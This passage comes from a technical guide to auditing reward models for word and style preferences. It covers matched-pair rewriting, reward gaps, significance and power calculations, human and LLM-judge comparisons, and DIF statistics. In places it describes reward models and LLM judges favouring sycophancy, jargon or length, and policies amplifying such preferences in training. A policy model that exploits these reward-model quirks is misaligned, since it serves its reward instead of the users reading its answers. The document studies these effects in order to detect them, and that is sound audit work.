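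The other assumption is that the incidental changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. This would fail if "crucial" raised a reward model's score more in polished prose than in prose full of errors. The method would then measure the word's effect in the rewriter's polished prose, which may differ from its effect in the policy's own responses.

### How well rewriting twice works

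To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to its score. They then added typing errors only to the reviews that did start with one. The reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, gave these scores to one review in which 30% of the words had errors:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
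|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference between the average scores of reviews with and without a vowel opening both became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

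In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured the effect of length on its scores, which should also be near zero. They varied their selection of about 9,000 film reviews to make long ones increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the simple difference in averages rose steeply. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. A similar experiment with 5,148 responses and the reward model ArmoRM gave the same pattern for helpfulness. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown, but it should not depend on how the researchers select the data.

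These experiments support using the method for errors that a rewriter corrects whether it is adding or removing the feature. They test the method less on changes that accompany the feature, because a rewriter has little reason to alter a review's tone or content to make it start with a vowel.

With several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the simple differences in averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long responses may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. One of their printed examples is a reason to treat that conclusion with some caution. ArmoRM scored the original, a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives, at 0.134, a longer rewrite at 0.174, and a shortened version of that rewrite at 0.163. The single-rewrite estimate for length is therefore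 0.040, and the double-rewrite estimate 0.010.

The first rewrite also fixed the capitals and punctuation, which probably explains part of the difference. But the second rewrite did not restore the original length. The first item was just "Smaller form factors available" in the original, while the "shortened" version still included an explanation. The double rewrite therefore compared a long text with a fairly long one, and may have understated the effect of length. When testing a word or phrase, the auditor can avoid this problem by having a program check that the second rewrite removed it.

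The method also needs a feature that makes sense for every response. When Reber and colleagues asked for negative sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". They read samples to find such problems and adjusted their instructions. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

For many lexical preferences, an auditor can use a simple program instead of a rewriter. The program can add "Hope this helps!" or replace "important" with "crucial" and correct the article, leaving everything else unchanged. Rewriting twice is more useful when the rest of the sentence has to change to fit the word.

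### Using the unedited response as the partner

Wang and colleagues define a matched pair as two rewrites of the same response, one with the feature and one without. To save money, their audit of the Skywork reward model rewrote each response only once, to add the feature, and paired the rewrite with the unedited response. This assumes that the unedited response lacks the feature, so they used GPT-5 mini to judge whether the feature was present in the unedited responses and in the rewrites. The last column here gives the difference between the shares of the two groups judged to have the feature.

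| Feature | Already present | Present after rewriting | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | 33.1% | 99.9% | 66.8 |
| Long bullet points in TikTok ideas | 29.7% | 77.3% | 47.6 |
| Cognitive psychology vocabulary | 13.3% | 96.4% | 83.1 |
| Explains terms in brackets | 5.5% | 99.9% | 94.4 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.7 |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.0% | 99.2% | 99.2 |

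When a response already has the feature, both halves of its pair have it, and the pair adds little or nothing to the average reward gap. If the edit affects the score only through the presence of the feature, the measured gap is roughly the true effect multiplied by the last column. A true effect of 1.0 would appear as about 0.48 for long bullet points and 0.67 for praising vigilance. The shortcut could have hidden some real preferences, but it matters very little for exact phrases and spacing. One remedy is to check each response before editing it, as He and colleagues do, and remove the feature where it is already present.

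The shortcut also leaves in the bias that rewriting twice removes. Every edit was an addition, so any general improvement by the rewriter would raise every reward gap. This was a real risk, since some of the original responses came from models with as few as 1 billion parameters and the rewriters were much more capable. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent it by telling the rewriters to leave mistakes and harmful content alone unless the edit required a change. They also ran four checks on the quality of the pairs:

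| Check | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | GPT-5 mini judges whether each rewrite has the feature | At least 91.8% do for 16 of the 17 features, and 77.3% for long bullet points |
| Invariance | Compare the reward gaps produced by three rewriters from different companies | Gaps for the same response are positively correlated |
| Rubric | GPT-5 mini scores each pair from 1 to 10 for how little else changed | The vast majority score 9 or 10 |
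| Classification | One language model guesses the feature from sample pairs, and another compares the guess with the real feature | In the vast majority of cases, they are essentially the same |

The checks make large accidental changes unlikely. Small changes could still pass, because the rubric allows minor unnecessary changes at a score of 9, and GPT-5 mini was also one of the three rewriters. The classification check shows that the feature is the most noticeable difference between the two responses, and this would be true even if the rewriter also corrected a few commas. Agreement between rewriters does not rule out a habit that all three share, such as correcting grammar.

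The printed pairs for triple spaces use identical words in both versions, so that result looks safe from this bias. The pairs for bracketed explanations are less clean. One rewrite adds "(waveforms: amplitude over time; frequencies: spectral components)" to an answer about hearing, which makes it longer and more informative. To isolate the effect of the brackets, an auditor could compare this version with one that gives the same information in an ordinary sentence. Rewriting twice would not isolate it, because removing the brackets would also remove the information.

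### Translating whole responses

Some edits, such as translation into another dialect, change nearly every sentence. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They removed examples containing code from RewardBench and translated the prompts and responses of the remaining 1,843 with two sets of rules. Ten rules changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

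All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better response after translation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. Both responses in each comparison were in the same dialect, so a constant penalty on the dialect would have cancelled out. The fall therefore suggests that the models were worse at judging quality in the translated text.

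Mire and colleagues then compared each response, written in what they call White Mainstream English, with its translation into African American Language. Every model scored the original higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is large. All 17 models preferred a reply in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language.

Part of this gap may be a penalty for bad translation. Speakers of African American Language helped validate both sets of rules, and rated texts from the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. The printed examples include "date of buth" for "date of birth", "other tops of financial crimes" for "other types", and "wase to manned" for "ways to manage". A reward model could give these lower scores as spelling mistakes without having any preference about dialect. To estimate the effect of such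 errors, an auditor could misspell a similar number of words in the mainstream version and measure how much its score changes.

The results from text written by people were much more mixed. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 passages in African American Language, mostly tweets, along with mainstream versions that people had written. Six models significantly preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred the African American Language versions, and two showed no significant preference. These texts had no prompts and were unlike a chatbot's responses, so we can't tell from them how the models would treat a well-translated response. But the mixed results show that the consistent preference in the machine-translated pairs could depend on how the researchers made those pairs.

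Yang avoided the problem of awkward answers by changing only the dialect of the question. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer twice, once after a reasoning problem in standard English and once after the same problem in African American Language. Eight showed a significant difference, but the effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations, and their direction depended on the task. With standard English, scores were 0.43 points higher for algorithm problems and 0.14 points lower for planning problems. This tests how reward models respond to a user's dialect, whereas a policy would learn from how they score dialect in its own responses.

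Yang also scored single tokens as answers to Christian and colleagues' question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". These scores did not predict how the models treated dialect in full problems.

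## Measuring the reward gap and comparing it with human judgement

After scoring 400 matched pairs, an auditor has 400 reward gaps, usually some positive and some negative. The auditor then needs to work out whether the gaps show a preference that training could amplify, and whether people share that preference.

### Summarising the gaps

The mean gap is the average of all the reward gaps. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the word scores higher, counting each tie as half a win.

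Win rate and mean gap can rank words in opposite orders. Suppose one word adds 3 points to the scores of 10% of responses and subtracts 0.1 from the rest. Its win rate is 10%, but its mean gap is 0.21. Another word adds 0.01 to every response, so its win rate is 100% and its mean gap is 0.01. A policy would gain far more reward from the first word, especially if it learned to use it only where it adds 3 points.

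Mean gaps from different reward models are not directly comparable, because one model may rank responses exactly as another does but spread their scores twice as far apart. To compare models, an auditor can divide the mean gap by the typical spread of scores among responses to one prompt:

$$\text{standardised gap} = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_{\text{within}}}, \qquad s_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i}$$

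Here d̄ is the mean gap, N is the number of prompts, and v_i is the variance of the scores of several responses sampled from the policy for prompt i. A gap of 0.12 in a model with a spread of 0.6 gives 0.20. A gap of 0.5 in a model with a spread of 5 gives 0.10, although the raw gap is about four times as large.

The reward gap should be divided by the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, because scores for different prompts have no common zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Training on pairs that share a prompt therefore does not determine whether answers about tax should score higher than poems. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, under simple assumptions,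 rewards differ more between prompts than within one. Dividing by the spread of all scores would therefore understate how much a word matters when a policy chooses between answers to one prompt.

Reber and colleagues also standardise their effects so they can compare reward models. To predict the result of training, however, the auditor needs the gap on the same scale as β, which is the raw gap unless the developer also standardises the rewards during training.

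### Standard errors for matched pairs

A different sample of prompts would have given a somewhat different mean gap. The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary from sample to sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two language models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of a response:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

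In this formula, s_d is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of pairs. Matching helps because the two responses in a pair share most of the features that affect their scores. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3, and the two versions of a response have a correlation of 0.955. The gaps then have a standard deviation of 0.9, and 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.045. Comparing 400 responses that contain the word with 400 unrelated ones would give a standard error of 0.21. The auditor would need about 8,900 responses in each group to reduce it to 0.045.

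The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which fails if several pairs come from the same prompt. If each prompt has m pairs and their gaps have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as the formula implies. For example, with five pairs for each of 400 prompts and a correlation of 0.6, the 2,000 pairs give the same precision as about 590 independent ones. Scoring five pairs per prompt instead of one lowers the standard error only from 0.045 to 0.037, and using new prompts for the extra pairs would have lowered it more.

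Ignoring this clustering can make a result look much more certain than it is. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. An auditor with the same number of pairs for every prompt can average the gaps for each prompt and apply the formula to those averages. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks each test question in six paraphrases and treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit.

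### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor builds one response pair for each of 400 prompts by swapping "important" for "crucial". The mean reward gap is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so the standard error is 0.045. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives a t statistic of about 2.7. If the swap had no effect on average, the probability of a t statistic at least this far from zero (the p-value) would be about 0.008. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor would conclude that the reward model has a preference between the two words.

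But suppose "crucial" was one of 200 words in the audit. Even if none of them had any effect, about ten would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarms at or below 5%. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 200, or 0.00025, so the auditor does not flag "crucial".

That outcome was likely from the start. With 400 prompts, a word needs a mean gap of about 0.165 to pass, so an audit of this size has only a 16% chance of flagging a word whose true gap is 0.12. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. Miller gives a formula for the sample size that achieves a chosen power, which for a scalar reward model simplifies to:

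$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2 \, s_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the true gap the audit should be able to detect. The first z is 3.66 for a threshold of 0.00025, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power. With a gap of 0.12, the formula gives about 1,140 prompts. For one word chosen in advance, the first z would be 1.96 and the audit would need about 440 prompts. Testing 200 words therefore takes only about 2.6 times as many prompts as testing one, but each word needs its own edit for each prompt, which makes 228,000 edits in all.

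Although the word was not flagged, "no significant preference" would be a poor description of this result, because the gap could matter a great deal. With a β of 0.05, the exp(d / β) formula gives an 11-fold increase in the word's odds. The 95% confidence interval for the mean gap runs from 0.03 to 0.21, which corresponds to a factor between about 2 and 64. A word that starts in 0.1% of responses could end up in anywhere from 0.2% to 6% of them.

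The Bonferroni correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. In an audit, a false alarm may only require another test, while a missed word could spoil a training run. An auditor could therefore use the first round to pick the 20 most suspicious words, then test those on new prompts with a threshold of 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. About 840 prompts would then give 80% power to detect a gap of 0.12.

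Wang and colleagues also had to combine results from three rewriters, and they wanted evidence that each preference appeared with at least two of them, in case one had made a systematic mistake. They took the middle of the three p-values, doubled it, and multiplied the result by 17, the number of features in the final test. With p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.3, the result is 0.0068, which is below their threshold of 0.01 even though the third rewriter's p-value is not significant.

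### Choosing the gap worth detecting

The 0.12 in this example came from the audit itself. It is better to choose the gap that matters before collecting any data, and to base it on the planned training. If the developer can accept a word's odds rising by a factor of M, the smallest gap worth detecting is:

$$\delta = \beta \ln M$$

This table applies the formula to a twofold and a tenfold rise. The prompt counts assume 200 words, 80% power and a standard deviation of 0.9.

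| β | Gap that doubles the odds | Prompts needed | Gap that multiplies the odds by ten | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.139 | 855 | 0.461 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 3,420 | 0.230 | 310 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 13,700 | 0.115 | 1,240 |
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 85,500 | 0.046 | 7,750 |

Halving β quadruples the number of prompts an audit needs, so an audit large enough for one training run may be far too small for another run with the same reward model but a smaller β.

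The acceptable factor, M, depends on how common the word already is. If a word appears in 0.1% of responses and the developer would tolerate 1%, M is about 10. If a word appears in 10% of responses and the limit is 20%, M is 2.25. Common words therefore need larger audits, but the auditor can find plenty of natural examples of them.

Cleaner edits also reduce the number of prompts needed. That number is proportional to the square of the gaps' standard deviation, so an edit that halves the standard deviation requires a quarter as many prompts. Swapping one word with a program will often require fewer prompts than using a rewriter, whose incidental changes add noise to every gap.

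### Showing that a word has no effect

Suppose the same audit gives "notably" a mean gap of 0.02, again with a standard deviation of 0.9. The t statistic is 0.4, so there is no sign of a preference. But a small enough audit would fail to find a preference for any word. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that compressing a model does no harm and recommends an equivalence test instead.

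In an equivalence test, the auditor first chooses a margin, which is the largest gap that would be harmless. They then run two one-sided tests to show that the true gap is below the margin and above minus the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits. For "notably", that interval runs from −0.054 to 0.094. With a β of 0.05, the auditor can rule out a tenfold rise in the word's odds, which would require a gap of 0.115, but not a twofold rise, which would require a gap of 0.035. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a twofold rise for a word with no effect, they would need about 5,800 prompts.

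Researchers often have to choose the margin by convention. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations and partly because it is smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. An auditor of a reward model has a better option, because β ln M bases the margin on the effect of a reward gap.

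An equivalence test is also useful with very large samples, when almost any effect becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reports the tightest margin the data support instead of testing against one fixed in advance. For "notably", that margin is 0.094. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a margin taken from the data rules out larger effects but doesn't show that smaller ones are harmless. It adds that effects below the margin can accumulate over repeated rounds of training. With a β of 0.05, a gap of 0.03 multiplies a word's odds by 1.8 in one round. After five rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy, the factor is 20.

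### Comparing reward models with people

A large, precisely measured reward gap may still be justified, since some wording really is better. To check this, Bharadwaj and colleagues showed the same matched pairs to reward models and to people. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness (touching on many aspects of a topic without saying anything specific).

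The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The questions for sycophancy had to express an opinion, so the researchers generated ones such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific. GPT-4o wrote the responses and rewrote each one twice, following the method of Reber and colleagues. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, scored the results. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote was used as the human judgement.

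The researchers call the reward models' win rate for a feature its "skew". These are the rates before any retraining, with a description in place of a number where the paper gives no exact figure.

| Feature | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
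| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

A reward model's win rate should be compared with the human win rate, not with 50%. The reward models preferred the version with jargon in slightly less than half of the pairs, while people preferred it in only a fifth, so an audit without human judgements might have missed the gap. Such an audit might also have flagged the models' extreme preference for structure, which people shared.

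Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with the choice between the two responses. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's, so people on average slightly disliked what the reward models liked. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but that compares only the sizes of the correlations, which are less informative than the signs.

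The results for jargon suggest how this can happen. Annotators slightly favoured jargon in the training data, but people mostly rejected it when the edits isolated it. Jargon probably accompanies expertise in ordinary responses. But different people judged the two datasets, so a difference in taste could also explain part of the change.

The edits did not fully isolate every feature. In the printed example for length, the longer response mentions "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels, so readers may have disliked its jargon as much as its length.

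### Comparing win rates with votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often the reward models and the human majority disagreed about individual pairs. The disagreement rate averaged 39.4%. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, 40.6% for sycophancy and 12.6% for structure.

Some of this disagreement comes from people disagreeing with one another. The researchers scored agreement as 1 when all three people chose the same response and as 2/3 when two of them did. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or a little less if some answered "tie". Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The majority's choice in any one length or sycophancy pair is therefore close to random, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. Agreement was higher for jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), but the vagueness pairs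 were judged by three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

Averages over 100 pairs are more reliable than single verdicts, but comparing a model's win rate with a human one can still mislead. Suppose that in every pair, 55% of people would choose the version with a certain feature. A reward model that predicted this perfectly would have a gap of 0.20 on every pair, so its win rate would be 100% and it would look badly biased.

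An auditor can avoid this problem by putting each reward gap into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the share of people that the model predicts would choose the version with the feature. The average of these predictions can be compared directly with the share of individual human votes, as long as nobody has rescaled the scores since training. The problem doesn't explain the results for length or jargon, because turning a slight preference into a fixed verdict moves the win rate further from 50%. For both features, people chose the version with the feature clearly less than 50% of the time, while the reward models' win rates were closer to 50% or above it.

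### Retraining on the five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models using much the same method as He and colleagues. They found pairs in the Skywork data in which neither response had a given feature, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

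This table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in win rate | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
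| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only vagueness and jargon show a clear improvement in agreement with people. The intervals are probably wider than necessary, because the calculation treats the results before and after retraining as separate samples even though they come from the same pairs.

Retraining may have done slight harm on structure and sycophancy. The reward models already matched people on structure and favoured sycophancy slightly less than people did, so lowering these preferences moved the models away from human opinion. Developers should therefore check that a reward model's preference is stronger than people's before training against it. They might still decide to train against sycophancy if they think people are too easily flattered.

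Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The win rate for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. The win rate for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Accuracy on the original RewardBench dropped by about 0.9% on average. The researchers did not train a policy to see whether it used less jargon.

### Do people like "delve"?

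Juzek and Ward ran two experiments on whether annotators themselves like the words that language models overuse.

The first experiment in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* was inconclusive. ChatGPT wrote two versions of short scientific abstracts, one containing at least three of 21 words that it overuses and the other containing none. Participants in India gave 607 usable ratings of 30 such pairs and slightly favoured the versions without the words (p = 0.17).

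Half of the pairs had "delve" in the first sentence of one version. In those, about 58% of ratings favoured the other version (p = 0.02). In the remaining pairs, about 52% favoured the version with the overused words, which is well within what chance would produce. Juzek and Ward had not planned to separate the two groups, so the result for "delve" needs confirmation. They suspect that participants had learned to associate the word with AI. The method may also have made the abstracts worse, since telling ChatGPT to use "surpasses" in an abstract that makes no comparison will produce an awkward sentence.

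The second experiment avoided this problem. Juzek and Ward generated 500 versions of each abstract without asking for any particular words, and chose their pairs from these. They left out every version containing any of the 21 words from the first study, so the experiment does not test "delve". In this experiment, 52.4% of ratings favoured the version with more overused words.

The evidence that the 52.4% result differs from 50% is weak. The test that found it significant treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but they cover only 30 pairs of abstracts. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between pairs and between participants. Its z statistic of 33 is for a test of whether the share differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. With the model's standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, that comparison gives a z of about 1.5 and a p of about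 0.13. The 95% interval runs from 49.3% to 55.5%.

By the log-odds rule, the top of that interval would justify a bonus of 0.22, and the bottom would justify a tiny penalty. With a β of 0.05, that bonus would multiply a word's odds by about 80. The annotators may therefore have no preference, or one strong enough to explain a great deal of overuse.

Spreading roughly the same total number of ratings over more pairs would have been more informative. Each pair received about 135 ratings, which measures opinion about that pair very precisely but gives little information about other pairs. Based on the variation between pairs that Juzek and Ward report, about 420 pairs with ten ratings each would have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 52.4%, if differences between participants are ignored.

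Even a precise result would apply only to the people in the study. In the second experiment, 90% of participants came from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Most published complaints about "delve" come from Europe and North America. Juzek and Ward could not tell whether annotators' age, variety of English or hurried work might make them favour such words. An audit can detect a difference in taste between annotators and intended users only if its human panel includes those users.

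### Human panels and language-model judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per human judgement, or $300 for three judgements on each of 100 pairs. Repeating this for each of 200 words would cost $60,000. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) puts the cost of a language-model judgement at about $0.001 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, the same number of judgements would cost about $60 with Gemini or $900 with Claude.

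A language model used as the judge may have the same preference as the reward model. Soumik gave five language models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close to them at 53%, but the other four models preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time.

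With only two people and 30 pairs, the human figure could be wrong by more than ten points, so the judge at 73% may not differ from people at all. The judges at the top of the range almost certainly choose Markdown more often than people do. But some of that difference could arise because a judge with the same slight preference as people may choose Markdown every time. In training, the policy would learn to use Markdown everywhere whether the judge's preference was stronger than people's or just applied more consistently.

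Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar problem with sycophancy. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The scalar reward models were closer to people than these judges were. An auditor who used the judges as the standard would have concluded that the reward models didn't reward sycophancy enough.

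The search by Wang and colleagues discards any preference that their judge shares. They expected the choice of judge to matter little and printed examples so that readers could check the results. Printing examples is a good way to catch false alarms, but readers can't check the faults that the search discarded because the judge shared them.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases do little harm when it compares a model before and after a change, because the same biases affect both ratings and cancel out. They would not cancel in a matched pair, where only one response contains the word. If the judge favors that word, its preference will bias the result.

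Some judges are less swayed by style. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested a judge of creative work on 50 pieces, half written by people and half by language models. A rewriter kept the ideas but made the human pieces sound like polished AI prose and the AI pieces sound casual. Polishing raised the average score by 0.40 on a scale from 10 to 50, and making the prose casual raised it by 0.52. Since opposite edits had almost the same effect, most of the increase probably came from rewriting in general, which is the bias that rewriting twice removes. If the two groups of texts are comparable, the effect of polish itself is half the difference between the two increases, or about −0.06. With only 50 pieces, the test can't rule out a moderate preference.

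Because judges differ this much, an auditor should test a judge on each kind of feature before relying on it. For example, the auditor could have people and the judge rate the same 100 pairs with stock openings, and use the judge for other openings only if its average preference is close to the people's. A judge that passes this test may still fail on bold text. The auditor can then collect human ratings for words whose reward gaps are large enough to matter in the planned training and for words on which judges disagree.

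Even a human panel may not show whether people share the preferences behind the smallest of these gaps. With a reward gap of 0.12, the reward model predicts that about 53% of people would choose the version with the word. Distinguishing 53% from 50% with 80% power would take about 2,200 independent ratings, or $2,200 per word at the rate Bharadwaj and colleagues paid. It may be more useful to ask readers about the change in word frequency that training would produce. The auditor could show them two sets of 20 responses, one with the word at its current rate and the other at the rate that the exp(d / β) formula predicts, and ask which set they would rather read.

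## What test-bias statistics add to edited pairs

The reward gap from an edited pair includes any side effects of the edit. An auditor could instead compare unedited responses that contain "crucial" with unedited ones that don't. But the two sets may also differ in quality, and a reward model should score better responses higher.

Test publishers face the same problem when one group of students does better than another on a question. The first group may know more about the subject, or the question may be unfair to the second. To help tell which, publishers look for differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) defines DIF as a substantial difference in how people from different groups perform on a question when their knowledge and skill are about equal.

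### Group gaps and DIF

Testing researchers call an overall difference in ability between groups "impact". Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, begin by separating it from DIF. In this invented example, the two are far apart:

| Students | Group 1 answering correctly | Group 2 answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Stronger | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
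| All | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Group 1 does far better on the question overall, but only because it has more strong students. Weaker students have a 20% chance of answering correctly in either group, and stronger students have an 80% chance, so the question shows no DIF.

*Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (2024) adds that impact carries over to other tests of the same ability, while DIF depends on the particular questions. The same reasoning gives a simple check on a reward model. If responses with "crucial" are better, other reward models should also score them higher. An advantage that appears with only one reward model is more likely to be that model's own preference. Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence that the responses are better, because models trained on the same data can share a fault.

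### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

ETS commonly measures DIF with a statistic that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. The analyst first sorts test takers into levels by their test scores. At each level, the analyst counts the right and wrong answers in the reference group (usually the majority) and the focal group (the one that the question may disadvantage). The statistic combines these counts into one odds ratio:

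$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k R_{1k} F_{0k} / n_k}{\sum_k F_{1k} R_{0k} / n_k}$$

R and F are the numbers of people in the reference and focal groups. The subscript 1 means a right answer and 0 a wrong one, and n_k is the total number of people at level k. If α is 1, the question favours neither group on average. If α is 2, people in the reference group have about twice the odds of answering correctly as people in the focal group at the same level.

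ETS then converts the odds ratio to its own scale:

$$\text{MH D-DIF} = -2.35 \ln \alpha$$

The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so odds ratios of 2 and 1/2 become −1.63 and +1.63. Positive values favour the focal group. The factor of 2.35 puts the result on the scale that ETS uses for question difficulty, where one standard deviation is 4 points. Dividing log-odds by about 1.7 converts them to standard deviations, so the factor is 4 / 1.7, or about 2.35.

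ETS sorts questions into three classes according to this value:

| Class | Rule | Odds ratio at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A (negligible) | Size below 1, or not significantly different from zero | 1.53 |
| B (intermediate) | Everything between A and C | |
| C (large) | Size at least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 | 1.89 |

### The same calculation for a word

To apply the method to a reward model, the auditor replaces each part of it:

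| Testing | Reward-model audit |
|---|---|
| Focal and reference groups | Responses with and without the word |
| Ability | Quality, rated without using the reward model |
| A correct answer | A higher reward than a fixed comparison response to the same prompt |

All responses to a prompt are compared with the same response, and these comparison responses should be of similar quality across prompts. Otherwise, a word that is common in responses to prompts with weak comparison responses will seem to help.

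Suppose people have rated 300 responses, and the auditor has sorted them into three quality levels of 100 each. Half of the responses at each level contain "crucial".

| Quality | With the word: preferred / not | Without it: preferred / not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 30 | 10 / 40 | 2.67 |
| Medium | 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 | 2.25 |
| High | 45 / 5 | 40 / 10 | 2.25 |

Putting the responses with the word on top, so that a value above 1 favours the word, gives:

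$$\frac{(20 \times 40 + 30 \times 30 + 45 \times 10)/100}{(10 \times 30 + 20 \times 20 + 40 \times 5)/100} = \frac{21.5}{9} \approx 2.39$$

On the ETS scale, that is 2.05 in favour of the word. The standard error is 0.64, so the value is clearly different from zero (p is about 0.001).

Class C also requires the value to be significantly greater than 1. The word barely qualifies, because its value is 1.648 standard errors above 1 and the one-sided 5% threshold is 1.645. If the reward model had preferred one fewer of the low-quality responses with the word, the result would have been class B. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 3.3, so 300 responses are enough to detect this preference but not to measure it precisely.

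### Keeping the scores

Counting wins discards most of the information in a scalar reward model's scores. The auditor also can't use the resulting odds ratio directly in the exp(d / β) formula, because the ratio depends on how much scores vary among responses of similar quality. If that variation follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a log odds ratio of 0.87 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.48. With a standard deviation of 3, the gap is 1.44.

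For the same reason, the ETS classes don't show which words are safe. A word with a value of 0.9 is in class A. With a standard deviation of 1, its reward gap would be about 0.21, and training with a β of 0.05 would still multiply the word's odds by nearly 70. ETS chose its cut-offs for exam questions, which nobody optimises against in this way.

Testing researchers have another statistic for questions worth several marks, the standardised mean difference. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, use it alongside the Mantel-Haenszel method. In an audit, it becomes:

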